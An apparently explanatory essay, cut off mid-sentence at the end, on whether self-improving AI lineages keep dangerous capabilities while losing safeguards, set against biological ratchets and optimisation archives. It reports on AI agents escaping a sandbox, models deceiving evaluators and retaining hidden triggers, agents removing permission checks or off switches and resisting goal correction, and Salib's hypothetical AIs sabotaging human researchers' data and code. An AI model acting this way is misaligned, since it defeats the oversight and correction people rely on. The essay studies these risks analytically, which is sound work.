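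| Tierra | Random errors | Competition for memory and processing time |

Boudry is right that the Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeder scenario as the PNAS paper defines it. But people who choose a coding test don't choose every trait of the agents that pass it. A safeguard that the test doesn't cover can disappear while people still control which agents reproduce, so the ratchet claim can be true without an ecosystem.

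Rana and Singh suggest assessing five properties of a system instead of relying on a single dividing line. These are whether it can copy itself, whether its changes persist, how it produces variants, what selection pressures act on it and what access it has to the outside world. A self-improving agent in a closed test environment might have lasting memory, a way of rewriting itself and a benchmark that selects among the results, but no means of copying itself elsewhere. It could lose safeguards over many generations without being able to spread. Rana and Singh would also require developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and other components, so that an investigator could find the generation in which a safeguard disappeared.

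### The exchange in 2026

In May 2026, Boudry published his answer to the PNAS paper in Quillette, as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and on his own website. In July, PNAS published a condensed version as a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, together with a reply from the paper's authors. Boudry then responded to the reply in *What Does AI Want?*

One objection to the domestication argument is that nobody centrally controls openly released models. Hobbyists, companies and criminals can all copy and modify them, so Müller and his co-authors think the process resembles ecology more than farming. Boudry answers that farming never had central control either. Thousands of farmers and breeders, each with their own preferences, produced the crops and dogs of the Middle Ages. He adds that such variety makes AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type.

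This answers the claim that many selectors amount to blind selection, but it does less to answer the worry about safeguards, because one unsafe version can do harm even if most are safe. Suppose 1,000 groups independently modify an open model, and each has a 0.5% chance of publishing a capable version without its safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. Anyone can then copy that version. The variety that Boudry finds reassuring makes such a version more likely.

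Müller and his co-authors also point out that selection happens in stages. A company may favour docile systems, but the platforms that use them may favour whatever holds people's attention or gets past filters. Boudry accepts that this could cause harm, and compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes, but he insists that the harm would still come from human intentions.

Under the odds rule for selection, if a developer's choices multiply the odds of carrying a safeguard by 1.2 in each generation and users' later choices multiply them by 0.8, the combined factor is 0.96 and the safeguard slowly declines. But the factors combine only if the next generation descends from the versions that users favoured. That is likely among open models, since people build on popular modified versions. If a company builds each new model from its own previous one, users' changes to their copies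 don't affect the next model unless the company also trains on data from their use.

A harder objection to answer is that developers, unlike farmers, select for cognitive ability and so weaken their own control. Boudry replies that chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. He thinks a drive to dominate must come either from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

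However, a coding agent's skill includes finding weaknesses in software, and its safeguards are software, whereas a chess program's skill is confined to chess, so greater skill gives it no new way around a safeguard. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay mentions a recent incident in which agents running on OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No long history of blind selection had shaped those agents. A single incident can't show that control declines from one generation to the next, but it shows that skilled agents can defeat safeguards without the evolved drive to dominate that Boudry considers necessary.

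The sides also talk past each other on deception. Müller and his co-authors say that models already deceive and that hidden triggers survive ordinary safety training, which makes it hard to select safe systems. Boudry responds that language models produce deceptive text when the context calls for it, much as they would declare their love in a romance, and that laboratories retrain models that behave this way. In his later essay, he adds that real deception requires the deceiver to have an interest of its own, and that a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

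A model that produces harmless text during tests and harmful text in use can mislead the people who select the next version, whether or not the model has interests. Boudry's point about retraining is more relevant, because retraining could lower the fitness of deceptive systems, though only where developers detect the deception.

Müller and colleagues argue that evaluators can test only behaviour, and that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse. Boudry agrees about the limits of testing but says that breeders always relied on outward traits. Breeding shows that such selection can produce docile animals. This is little reassurance about rare failures, because a failure in a widely used AI system could harm many people at once, whereas a dangerous dog harms a few.

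Some of the dispute is about what to do while the facts remain uncertain, not about how likely self-improving systems are to lose safeguards. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that restrictions cause harm too, and blames excessive caution about nuclear power for avoidable deaths from fossil-fuel pollution.

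Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. The PNAS authors want human control of AI reproduction to be centralised and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry thinks some systems will probably go feral eventually, reproducing without human supervision, but he expects defenders to keep them in check as they do with computer viruses. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication often leaves them less fit to live in the wild, but that many have managed to live there anyway.

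### When the AI does the selecting

The domestication argument changes when the system being improved also chooses its own successors. Boudry and Friederich conclude that selection still wouldn't be blind, because an advanced AI would use foresight to decide which features to keep. They see no reason to expect its choices to be blinder than a human breeder's.

But dogs became docile because the people who bred them had foresight and also wanted docile dogs. An AI system selecting its own successors would have the foresight but might select for something else. Boudry and Friederich avoid part of this problem by leaving aside the argument that power and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal. That argument doesn't depend on evolution.

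Boudry's later position makes the problem look less pressing for current systems. In *What Does AI Want?* he distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and centre on a self, from the narrow targets that people give to programs. He thinks language models have only such targets and do nothing until someone gives them a task. If he is right, they have no lasting goals to impose on their successors, and none that would lead them to protect a safeguard. The domestication argument is therefore most reassuring for systems with few goals of their own, while the goal-preservation argument applies only to systems with stable goals.

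### Why an agent would keep its goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable goal-directed system would try to preserve its goals, because it would judge any proposed change by the goals it has now. Suppose an agent's only goal is to cure diseases, and someone offers to change that goal to winning at chess. A chess-playing successor would cure fewer diseases, so the agent rejects the offer, even though the successor would be pleased with the change.

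An agent that understands the consequences of changing its goals generally has a reason not to change them. One exception is when other agents can inspect its code. It might then serve its current goal better by adopting a different one, for example to make a promise believable.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, turns this into a rule for self-improvement. The machine starts with a formal description of its hardware, its environment and its own code, along with a utility function that measures success. While it works, it searches for a proof that rewriting part of its code now will yield more expected utility than continuing to search, and it makes the rewrite only if it finds one. The machine therefore uses its current utility function to judge every change, including changes to the part that searches for proofs.

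Such a machine protects a safeguard well if the safeguard is part of its utility function, but it will delete one that is only a slow piece of code as soon as it can prove that doing so would increase utility. The guarantee also depends on the formal description being correct, and nobody knows how to write a usable one for a large neural network acting in the real world. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proofs with tests. It therefore loses the protection of judging each change against a complete statement of the machine's goals, because a coding score covers only what its tasks measure.

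### Why an agent might decline to improve

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an agent might choose not to create a successor if it can't be sure the successor will share its goals. He uses words such as "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how goal-directed systems would act.

He makes three claims. The first is that an AI system has the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as people do. Copying its objective function (the formula that determined its rewards in training) may not give the successor the AI's own goals, because the AI may not have learned to pursue what that formula rewards. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI received a reward for opening chests and needed keys to open them. In training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as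 chests, it collected all the keys anyway, apparently having learned to value them for their own sake.

Salib imagines an AI trained to make paper clips that has come to value bending metal into paper clips. It trains a successor with the same objective function, and the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient. The successor is an improvement according to the objective function, but by the first AI's standard it wastes metal on the wrong activity. The first AI can't simply copy its goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of numbers in its network that it can't interpret.

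His second claim is that AI systems will probably recognise this danger before they can do anything about it. The outcome depends on the order in which three abilities emerge: improving oneself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor. An agent that can align its successors before it recognises the risk never has to stop improving. Otherwise, an agent that recognises the risk before it can improve itself will wait, and one that recognises it later will improve for a while and then stop. Salib expects recognising the risk to come first, because deliberate self-improvement requires much the same understanding of goals, plus advanced research skill. He expects alignment to come last, because an aligned capable system is just one of many possible capable systems. If alignment is easier than he expects, people could probably achieve it too.

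The third claim is that AI systems could jointly resist pressure to improve. Coordination would be easier because there would be few of them at first, and they might be able to inspect one another's code or predict the behaviour of exact copies. Salib suggests they might even stop human researchers from building better AI by corrupting the researchers' data or putting bugs in the researchers' code. That would slow the growth of capabilities, but an AI that sabotages research to protect its goals has already broken the safeguards people would most want it to keep.

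How cautious an agent would be depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Let *V* be the value, by its current goals, of staying as it is. Let *G* be the value of having a more capable successor with the same goals, and *B* the value of having one with different goals. If the successor keeps the goals with probability *q*, creating it is worthwhile when

*qG* + (1 − *q*)*B* > *V*, or *q* > (*V* − *B*) / (*G* − *B*)

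| Value of staying the same (*V*) | Successor keeps the goals (*G*) | Successor changes them (*B*) | Confidence needed (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 0 | 91% |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 200 | −1,000 | 92% |

With these invented values, an agent facing a tenfold gain might proceed even if it expected to lose its goals nine times out of ten. Salib's conclusion is most plausible when the gain is modest or a hostile successor would do great damage. Repeated improvement increases the danger because small risks of losing the goals compound over many steps, as the 1% losses of safety compliance did in Lin and colleagues' example.

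Critics point out that an agent can become more capable without making a new mind. It can use faster processors, gather knowledge, write tools, or run temporary copies that delete themselves when they finish. Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively low-risk way to improve, but he thinks a large increase in speed might still change an agent's priorities. He also warns that copies could compete with the original if each has a goal that refers to itself, such as maximising the metal that it personally bends. Keeping a backup of the original might not help, since a successor with different goals would have a reason to stop anyone from restoring the original.

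Given these replies, Salib's argument is strongest for large changes to a model's weights. Many self-improving agents instead change their tools, notes and surrounding code, which can add capabilities with less risk to goals stored in the weights. The surrounding code often contains permission checks, so the changes an agent would consider safest for its own goals may be the most likely to remove safeguards.

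Selection also favors agents that are willing to create successors, because an agent that declines has no descendants in the loop. Its operators may replace it or retrain it to cooperate, so refusing may not keep it as it is. Salib also excludes from his argument systems that are unaware of their own goals and that people use as tools to improve AI, though he considers them a serious danger. Current language models belong to this group if Boudry is right about them.

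### Safeguards inside the goal and outside it

An agent that protects its goals will protect a safeguard only if the safeguard is part of those goals or serves them. For example, an agent might handle 1,000 customer requests a day but expose private data twice. A permission check would prevent both exposures but reduce the number of requests to 950. If the agent cares only about how many requests it completes, it gains 50 a day by removing the check. If it also cares about privacy, it keeps the check as long as it regards each exposure as worse than losing 25 requests.

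The two agents might behave identically while neither can edit the check, but they differ once they can. The agent that cares only about requests would look for a way to remove the check. The agent that cares about privacy might even repair a damaged check, which would raise the rate at which a lineage restores lost safeguards.

The system might still leave the check in place if it expected its operators to notice the removal and shut it down. But this protects the check only as long as that expectation lasts, and a version that found an undetectable way around the check would have no reason not to use it.

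Some safeguards are hard to include in a goal. An agent can't complete its task if it is switched off, so an agent with almost any task has some reason to disable its off switch. It has a similar reason to stop people from correcting its goals. An agent that protects its goals will protect honesty if it really values honesty, but it will also resist retraining if it has learned the wrong thing. Salib's metal-bending AI would defend its mistake as firmly as another AI would defend a good rule. Goal preservation can therefore entrench a safeguard or weaken one, depending on what the founder learned.

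Even an agent that values a safeguard may lose it by accident. It can reject a change only if it foresees the effect on its goals. If it can't interpret its own weights, further training could alter those goals without its noticing. A stable goal therefore protects a safeguard much better against deliberate removal than against drift.

### The questions that divide the sides

Five questions separate those who expect a ratchet from those who don't.

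1. Are gains in capability really seldom lost? The critics of the ratchet say little about this, but the claim fails if self-improving systems forget dangerous skills about as easily as they acquire them.
2. What do safeguards cost? If a safeguard costs almost nothing, or prevents failures that the fitness signal registers, selection will leave it alone or favour it.
3. Do safeguards erode over many generations in practice, and why? A decline could come from selection, from drift or from an agent deliberately removing what obstructs it. A goal that includes the safeguard would help most against deliberate removal.
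4. Can outside checks hold? A check that the system can't edit could preserve safeguards even in an agent that doesn't value them, provided later versions don't learn to get around it.
5. Who selects, and for what? Boudry and Friederich rely on people who want docile systems. Their reassurance weakens if those people reward something else, can't see what they are selecting, or hand the choice over to the AI system.

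## Traits kept and traits lost in biological and cultural evolution

Organisms and human societies have kept some of the traits they gained and lost many others. Biologists call several of the processes responsible ratchets. Some of these preserve traits, but the best known, Muller's ratchet, degrades them.

### Muller's ratchet

An organism that reproduces without sex passes on its whole genome, including any damage. Its offspring may gain new harmful mutations but hardly ever lose inherited ones, because that requires a rare mutation that exactly reverses the earlier one. Suppose the least damaged members of a population have three harmful mutations each. If by chance they all die without leaving an equally healthy descendant, the best that remain have four, and the population has almost no way back to three. Metzger and Eule (2013), in *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate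 of Muller's Ratchet*, describe each such loss as a click of the ratchet, named after the geneticist Hermann Muller.

The ratchet clicks more often when the least damaged class is small. Let *U* be the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring and *s* the share of fitness that each one removes. If the number of mutations per individual follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m*, selection lowers that mean to *m*(1 − *s*), and new mutations then add *U*. The two effects balance when *m*(1 − *s*) + *U* = *m*, which gives *m* = *U*/*s*. A Poisson distribution with this mean has a share e^(−*U*/*s*) at zero, so in a population of *N* the least damaged class numbers about

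*N* · e^(−*U*/*s*)

With a population of *N* = 10,000 and a harm per mutation of *s* = 0.1, the best class has 67 individuals when the mutation rate *U* is 0.5 and fewer than one when *U* is 1. When *U* is 1, the population soon loses this class, and then the next best one. Halving the harm per mutation shrinks the class as much as doubling the mutation rate. Mild damage can therefore be more dangerous in the long run than severe damage, because selection removes its carriers more slowly.

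Recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, undoes the ratchet. A parent with damage in one gene and a parent with damage in another can have offspring with no damage in either gene. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* models plants that mostly make seeds without sex. In the model, a recombination rate of 6% restores the least damaged class within one generation cycle. Without recombination, a population of 1,000 would lose that class after 32 to 3,570 generations, depending on how one calculates the rate of loss.

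Muller's ratchet resembles the loss of safeguards more than the keeping of capabilities. Small defects accumulate and nothing restores what is lost, as in Lin and colleagues' example of a steady 1% decline. A loop that doesn't score safety is worse off than Muller's organisms because it has no selection against broken safeguards. Copying a safeguard back from another lineage or an older version would serve the same purpose as recombination. But the ratchet damages useful genes as readily as any others, so a population where defects accumulate quickly loses abilities too.

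### Changes that later changes lock in

A trait becomes entrenched when later changes depend on it. A well-studied case is the glucocorticoid receptor, a protein that the hormone cortisol activates and that helps vertebrates regulate their long-term response to stress. In *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton (2009) inferred the sequences of two ancestral receptors from living animals and made both proteins in the laboratory. The older receptor responded to several hormones, while the younger one, from about 40 million years later, responded only to cortisol. Earlier work had shown that seven of the 37 amino acid changes between the two could account for the switch.

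When the team reversed those seven changes in the younger receptor, it stopped responding to any hormone, even at very high concentrations, instead of regaining its old function as expected. They traced the failure to five of the other 30 changes, which had weakened parts of the protein that supported its old shape. When they reversed those five as well, the receptor again responded to all the hormones, almost as sensitively as its ancestor.

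Reversing the five later mutations first, while the main switch was still in place, did not improve the old function, and most combinations of reversals made the receptor worse. Selection for the old function therefore couldn't have led the protein back one step at a time.

The irreversible change here was a narrowing, since the receptor had lost its response to the other hormones. Entrenchment can make a loss permanent as easily as a gain. In a self-improving agent, later code might come to rely on either the presence or the absence of a permission check. Bridgham and colleagues also expect a change to remain easy to reverse if it comes from a single mutation or from several that act independently.

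Shah, McCandlish and Plotkin (2014) used simulations to estimate how common entrenchment is in *Historical Contingency and Entrenchment in Protein Evolution Under Purifying Selection*. In each of 100 runs, a bacterial protein of 238 amino acids went through 50 successive changes under selection for its original stability. Most changes had almost no effect on fitness when they occurred. Yet in about 81% of comparisons, undoing a change did more harm after later changes had accumulated than it would have done immediately. The later changes had passed selection in a protein that already contained the earlier one, and many would have been harmful without it.

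When Shah and colleagues changed the simulation so that selection favoured a new level of stability, the result reversed, and beneficial changes became easier to undo over time. Changes that shift stability in the same direction can partly replace one another, so a protein with many of them can lose any one with little harm. This is a problem for the ratchet claim, because a loop that selects for ever higher scores looks more like this simulation than the first.

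Biologists disagree about which kind of selection produces entrenchment. In *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*, Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026) examined another type of simulation, whose rules came from thousands of related proteins with different functions. The simulated proteins could leave the range found in real proteins with the same function after as few as three changes. When the researchers prevented this, they saw only limited entrenchment, and they suggest that strong entrenchment in nature probably reflects adaptation. *Senescence and entrenchment in evolution of amino acid sites* reports contrary evidence from vertebrate and insect genomes. Entrenchment was strong at sites where selection mostly removes changes, but at sites where selection has favoured change, the current amino acid tended to become less suitable with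 time.

Direct measurement also gives mixed results. *Mapping mutational effects along the evolutionary landscape of HIV envelope* compares the outer proteins of two HIV strains and estimates the effect of giving each protein the other's amino acid at each site where they differ. The swaps are harmful on average, as entrenchment predicts, but a substantial number are not.

The effects of a genetic change may be reversible even when the change itself is not. *Meeting Report on Experimental Approaches to Evolution and Ecology* summarizes a report by the biologist Nobuhiko Tokuriki that enzymes in his experiments could return to an earlier activity although their genes could not return to the earlier sequence. Similarly, a capability is dangerous because of what it lets a system do. A system might lose a dangerous skill without reversing the steps by which it learned it, and it might regain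 the skill in a new way after someone has deleted the original code.

### Dependence without advantage

A part can become indispensable without ever having improved anything. Biologists call this constructive neutral evolution, and *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a clock. One powered gear drives the hands. Someone adds a second gear with its own power source, and the clock runs exactly as before. Later the first gear loses its power, but the second keeps the clock going. Removing the second gear would now stop the clock.

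Genes can go through the same sequence. An accidental duplication gives a cell two copies of a gene when it needs only one. A mutation that damages one function of the first copy is then harmless, so it may spread by drift. A mutation that damages a different function of the second copy may spread the same way. After both mutations, the cell needs both copies to do what one did before, and selection removes any descendant that loses either.

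This process runs mostly in one direction because, as *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* explains, many mutations can add a new dependence but only a few can return a system to its simpler state. For example, some ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, reassemble scrambled genes before using them. Once a cell can do this, mutations scramble a gene further far more often than they put its pieces back in exactly the right order.

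Some of this complexity appears to serve no function. Many proteins form groups of two or more identical copies, and *An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes* concludes that for a significant fraction of them, the grouping probably adds nothing to their biochemical function. But systems can also become simpler again. *Evolution towards simplicity in bacterial small heat shock protein system* describes a family of bacteria that lost one of two partner proteins while the remaining one evolved a new activity.

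The argument that selection preserves capabilities assumes that each capability raises the score, but neutral dependence can preserve one that didn't raise it when it first appeared. An agent might write a tool it hardly needs, let other tools call it, and later delete the code that used to do the same job, which makes the tool necessary. A safeguard could become entrenched in the same way. If an agent's planning code starts to read the log that a safety check writes, a version without the check will fail at ordinary tasks, and a loop that selects only for task performance will reject it.

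### What Dollo's law says

The Belgian palaeontologist Louis Dollo stated in 1893 that an organism never returns exactly to a former state, even in its former conditions, because it keeps some trace of the stages in between. Under this principle, known as Dollo's law, a lineage can still lose one organ after another, as long as it never returns exactly to a former state. The law therefore does not support the idea that evolution never gives anything up, although it may seem to.

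The version that biologists often apply to family trees predicts that lost structures will stay lost. Vertebrates evolved hard teeth once, and the ancestors of birds, turtles and seahorses each lost them separately. This pattern of rare gain and frequent loss is close to what the ratchet claim predicts for safeguards and the reverse of what it predicts for capabilities.

The law also has apparent exceptions. One group of frogs seems to have regained teeth in the lower jaw, and some lizards seem to have returned to laying eggs after their ancestors bore live young. Biologists infer most such cases from reconstructed family trees, which later evidence may revise.

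### How unused traits disappear

Gene loss is widespread. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans can't, because the gene for the last enzyme in the process stopped working in an ancestor. The most likely reason is that the ancestor's food already contained enough of the vitamin, so the loss did no harm.

The chance that a loss spreads depends on its effect on fitness and on the size of the population. The simulations by Shah and colleagues use a standard formula for this. If *r* is fitness before the loss divided by fitness after it, a single individual's loss eventually spreads to a whole population of *N* with probability

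(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*^*N*)

When the loss has no effect, *r* is 1 and the probability is simply 1/*N*.

| Effect of the loss on fitness | Chance of spreading, population of 10 | Chance of spreading, population of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% lower | 9.6% | practically zero |
| None | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1% higher | 10.5% | 1% |

In the large population, selection almost always preserves a trait if losing it lowers fitness by 1%. If losing it raises fitness by 1%, the loss is about a hundred times more likely to spread than a neutral change. In a population of ten, whether the trait is lost depends almost entirely on chance in both cases. The same formula applies whether the trait is an eye, a skill or a safeguard.

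Evolution can remove a trait that uses a lot of energy once it stops being useful. River populations of the Mexican cavefish can see, but several populations that moved into caves became blind. Damian Moran and colleagues estimated in 2015 that vision uses about 15% of the resting energy of a young one-gram fish, which is a lot for an animal living in the dark with little food. Saving energy may not be the whole explanation, since genetic drift also damages genes that a fish no longer uses.

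Blindness in cavefish is not always permanent. In 2008, Richard Borowsky reported that when he mated blind fish from different caves, some of their offspring could see. Different genes had broken in different caves, so each parent supplied working copies of genes that were broken in the other. Although each population had lost its sight, the species as a whole still had the genes needed for it.

Biologists can watch such losses directly in Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli*. He started 12 populations in 1988 and has kept them on glucose since. Within 2,000 generations, all 12 had lost the ability to feed on ribose, another sugar. Vaughn Cooper and colleagues found in 2001 that bacteria without the ribose genes grew 1% to 2% better on glucose, and that about 5 cells in 100,000 lost the genes in each generation. Under the odds rule, a type with a 1.5% advantage would grow from that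 share to 99% of the population in about 970 generations, which fits the observed loss within 2,000. Selection removed this capability in the same way that Lin and colleagues expect it to remove burdensome safeguards.

The bacteria lost most unused abilities more slowly, if at all. Cooper and Lenski reported in 2000 that the bacteria had become worse at using many other foods. But when Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx measured growth directly after 50,000 generations, they found few losses outside the populations with unusually high mutation rates. An unused ability can evidently survive for a very long time if keeping it does little harm and mutations are rare. Essential genes had more protection. *Universal Constraints on Protein Evolution in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* describes evidence that selection preserved the genes the founding strain needed to live, even in the six populations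 that mutated fastest.

Vaccine makers have weakened dangerous viruses by growing them where they don't need the traits that cause disease in people, so that those traits decay. In the 1930s, Max Theiler's team grew yellow fever virus through well over 100 rounds in animal tissue, mostly from chickens. The virus adapted to that tissue and lost most of its ability to cause disease in people, and doctors still use its descendants as a vaccine. The weakened viruses in the oral polio vaccine have been less stable. Only a few mutations make one of them harmless, and when it circulates among unvaccinated people, those mutations sometimes reverse and the virus causes paralysis. This fits Bridgham and colleagues' expectation that simple changes are easy to undo. A dangerous capability can therefore disappear through disuse and still be only a few changes from returning.

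### Antibiotic resistance after the drug is gone

Antibiotic resistance is the closest biological parallel to a dangerous capability that is a burden to maintain. It spreads while the drug is in use, but it often slows the growth of the bacteria that carry it. If slower growth alone determined whether resistance persisted, doctors could eliminate it by withdrawing the drug and waiting.

Antibiotic resistance sometimes declines when the drug is withdrawn. China banned colistin from animal feed in 2017, and the share of human *E. coli* samples resistant to it fell from 19% to 5%, according to *Reversion is most likely under high mutation supply*. *Rapid decline of bacterial drug-resistance in an antibiotic-free environment through phenotypic reversion* (Dunai, Spohn and colleagues, 2019) found that resistance in laboratory *E. coli* strains with several resistance mutations frequently declined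 within 480 generations without antibiotics.

Cutting the use of an antibiotic does not always reduce resistance to it. British doctors cut their prescriptions of sulphonamides, an older group of antibiotics, by about 97% during the 1990s. Virve Enne and colleagues reported in 2001 that the share of *E. coli* resistant to them had nevertheless gone from about 40% to 46%. The resistance gene often sat on the same small ring of DNA as genes for resistance to other drugs, which doctors were still prescribing. Bacteria that needed those other genes kept this one too. Dangerous skills in an AI system may persist for a similar reason if they are bundled with skills that the self-improvement loop still rewards.

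Bacteria can also keep resistance by reducing the harm it does to their growth. *Molecular insights into antimicrobial resistance in human bacterial pathogens* notes that mutations elsewhere in the genome, called compensatory mutations, frequently restore growth while leaving resistance intact. Compensatory mutations can arise in more ways than reversals, because only one exact change reverses a given mutation, whereas changes at many sites may offset its harm.

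Suppose any of 20 possible mutations would restore half of the growth that bacteria lost by becoming resistant, and one other would restore all of it by removing the resistance. All 21 occur equally often. A new mutation's chance of surviving its first few generations is roughly proportional to its advantage, so the reversal is twice as likely to survive as any one of the others. In a small population, where successful mutations come one at a time, the first to spread still leaves the resistance in place in about 91% of cases. In a very large population, both types arise together, and the bacteria that have recovered all their growth outcompete the rest. This explains why, as *Reversion is most likely under high mutation supply* concludes, bacteria are most likely to revert when mutations are plentiful and compensation is incomplete.

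Compensation slows the return of sensitive bacteria. If resistance lowers growth by 5%, sensitive bacteria take 179 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99% under the odds rule. If compensation reduces that growth loss to 0.5%, the same change takes about 1,830 generations.

Mutations that compensate for the cost of resistance can also make bacteria dependent on the resistance. In experiments published in 1997, Stephanie Schrag and colleagues took *E. coli* that had adapted to the cost of resisting streptomycin and restored the original, sensitive form of the gene. These bacteria did between 4% and 30% worse per generation than those that stayed resistant, because the compensating mutations helped only in combination with resistance. Withdrawing the drug could therefore no longer favour sensitive bacteria.

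Some secondary mutations instead reduce both resistance and the fitness disadvantage it causes. The bacteria then become sensitive again without reversing the original mutation, which Dunai and colleagues call phenotypic reversion. The outcome for a given strain is hard to predict. *Rapid Decline of Ceftazidime Resistance in Antibiotic-Free and Sublethal Environments* follows resistant bacteria from three genetic backgrounds and concludes that the decline in resistance depends on the background.

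Even when withdrawing a drug succeeds in reducing resistance, a few resistant bacteria usually remain. If they make up 1% of the population when the drug is used again, and it kills 90% of the sensitive bacteria in each generation, half the population is resistant after two generations.

A self-improving agent might likewise delete a burdensome skill, or it might shorten the skill's stored instructions and load them only when a task calls for them. The second response would remove most of the burden but keep the danger. Compensation, which reduces a trait's burden without removing the trait, could also help safeguards. While a drug prevents resistant bacteria from losing their resistance, they evolve forms of it that burden them less. Similarly, if a developer puts a safety check where the agent can't remove it, versions of the agent that work efficiently with the check will score higher,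 and the check's overhead may fall over the generations.

### Skills that people pass on

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared human culture to a ratchet. People learn a technique from others, improve it and teach the improved form, so that after many generations a society has tools that no one could have invented alone. Improvements accumulate only if learners copy well enough to keep what their teachers knew.

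The anthropologist Joseph Henrich turned this condition into a model in 2004. Each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical learner falls short by an amount that grows with *α*, the difficulty of the skill. The results vary by an amount *β*, so a few learners do better than their model through luck or insight. From one generation to the next, the group's average skill changes by

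−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill accumulates only when the number of learners, *N*, is greater than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). If *α* is five times *β*, 84 learners are enough, but if it is nine times *β*, the group needs about 4,550. A group that shrinks or becomes isolated should therefore lose its most difficult skills first, even if everyone still values them.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago and left a population of probably a few thousand. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones in older sites but few or none in sites from recent millennia, and Europeans later recorded a much smaller range of tools in Tasmania than on the mainland. Henrich concluded that the Tasmanians had too few people to maintain the more complex skills.

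Other researchers dispute this. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited their way of life, and that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on their environment than on population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues challenged the general link between population size and cultural complexity in 2016. People may have stopped fishing because they could get more from other food for the same effort, and archaeologists can't easily tell an abandoned tool from a forgotten one. Both explanations describe a society that stopped using capabilities it once had, but Henrich attributes this to copying errors that removed useful skills, while his critics think people no longer had enough reason to use them.

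Copying errors of this kind hardly threaten an agent's saved tools, but they could affect skills that a laboratory's new model must relearn from data.

### When a trait persists

A trait is more likely to last if its carriers keep using it, because those without it do worse. It is also more likely to last if it takes little energy or effort to maintain, since losing it then brings little benefit, although drift may still eliminate it. If later changes depend on a trait, it can persist even after it stops being useful itself.

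Dangerous capabilities will meet these conditions to different degrees. In an agent that repairs software, skill at finding flaws meets them well. If the same agent once learned to imitate a particular person's voice but has had no task that required it since, the biological cases give no reason to expect that ability to stay active. The claim that dangerous capabilities persist therefore holds best for skills with everyday uses.

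Selection often doesn't favor keeping safeguards, because ordinary tests don't reward checks against rare disasters. A developer can make a safeguard more likely to persist by testing it in every generation, reducing the resources it uses, or making other functions depend on it. Biology offers no general rule that harmful traits persist while protective ones are lost.

Software can also preserve unused traits more easily than organisms can. An unused gene can still mutate, but an unused file stays intact for as long as someone stores it, which costs almost nothing. Skills inside a neural network are less protected, because training on a new task can change the same weights that encode the old skills.

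## What optimisation algorithms and trained networks keep and lose

Engineers can decide in advance what a search algorithm will keep. Many algorithms follow a rule called elitism, under which the best version so far always survives into the next generation. If the best version has score *b* and a new version scores *s*, the best score in the next generation is

max(*b*, *s*)

which can't be lower than *b*. The measured score of the lineage therefore rises or stays the same, however bad the new versions are. No biological process comes this close to guaranteeing that something will "only increase", as Lin and colleagues say of capabilities.

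But the guarantee covers only the total score. Suppose the current version solves 50 of 100 test tasks and a new one solves 53. The algorithm will keep the new version even if it gained 13 tasks and lost 10. The guarantee also doesn't protect a trait that no task measures, such as a permission check.

A stricter rule would reject any version that fails a task its predecessor solved. This would protect every skill and safeguard that the developer tests. But agents built on language models don't perform identically every time. If an unchanged agent has a 98% chance of repeating each of 50 earlier successes, it will repeat all 50 only 36% of the time. The rule would then reject most harmless changes along with the harmful ones.

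### When a lucky version stays in place

Suppose 20 versions of an agent each solve 50% of tasks in the long run, and each attempts 100 tasks. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 59 by luck alone. If the algorithm keeps that version and its recorded score, even a better version can easily score too low to replace it. The table compares this rule with one that runs new tests on both versions.

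| Challenger's long-run pass rate | Chance of beating the recorded 59 | Chance of winning if both take a new test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 55% | 18% | 76% |
| 60% | 54% | 92% |

The lucky version also keeps its unmeasured traits. If it lacks a permission check, an equally able version with the check restored would need about 35 attempts, on average, to replace it. The same is true of an equally able version without the check if the lucky one has it. A lucky score therefore slows both the loss of a safeguard and its restoration.

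### Archives

An optimisation algorithm that keeps only its current version, with no archive of earlier ones, permanently loses any trait that an accepted change removes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of self-rewriting coding agents that Boudry and the PNAS paper disagree about, relies on such an archive. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran it for 80 rounds, with one new agent per round. Agents with high scores and few offspring were the most likely to become parents, but every archived agent had some chance. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The system did worse when each agent had to build on the most recent version, because it could not return to earlier agents with mediocre scores, some of which turned out to be useful starting points.

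An old trait can stay out of sight for a long time in such a system and still return. Suppose the archive grows by one agent per round and picks parents with equal probability. The chance that the tenth agent has never become a parent by the time the archive holds 80 is

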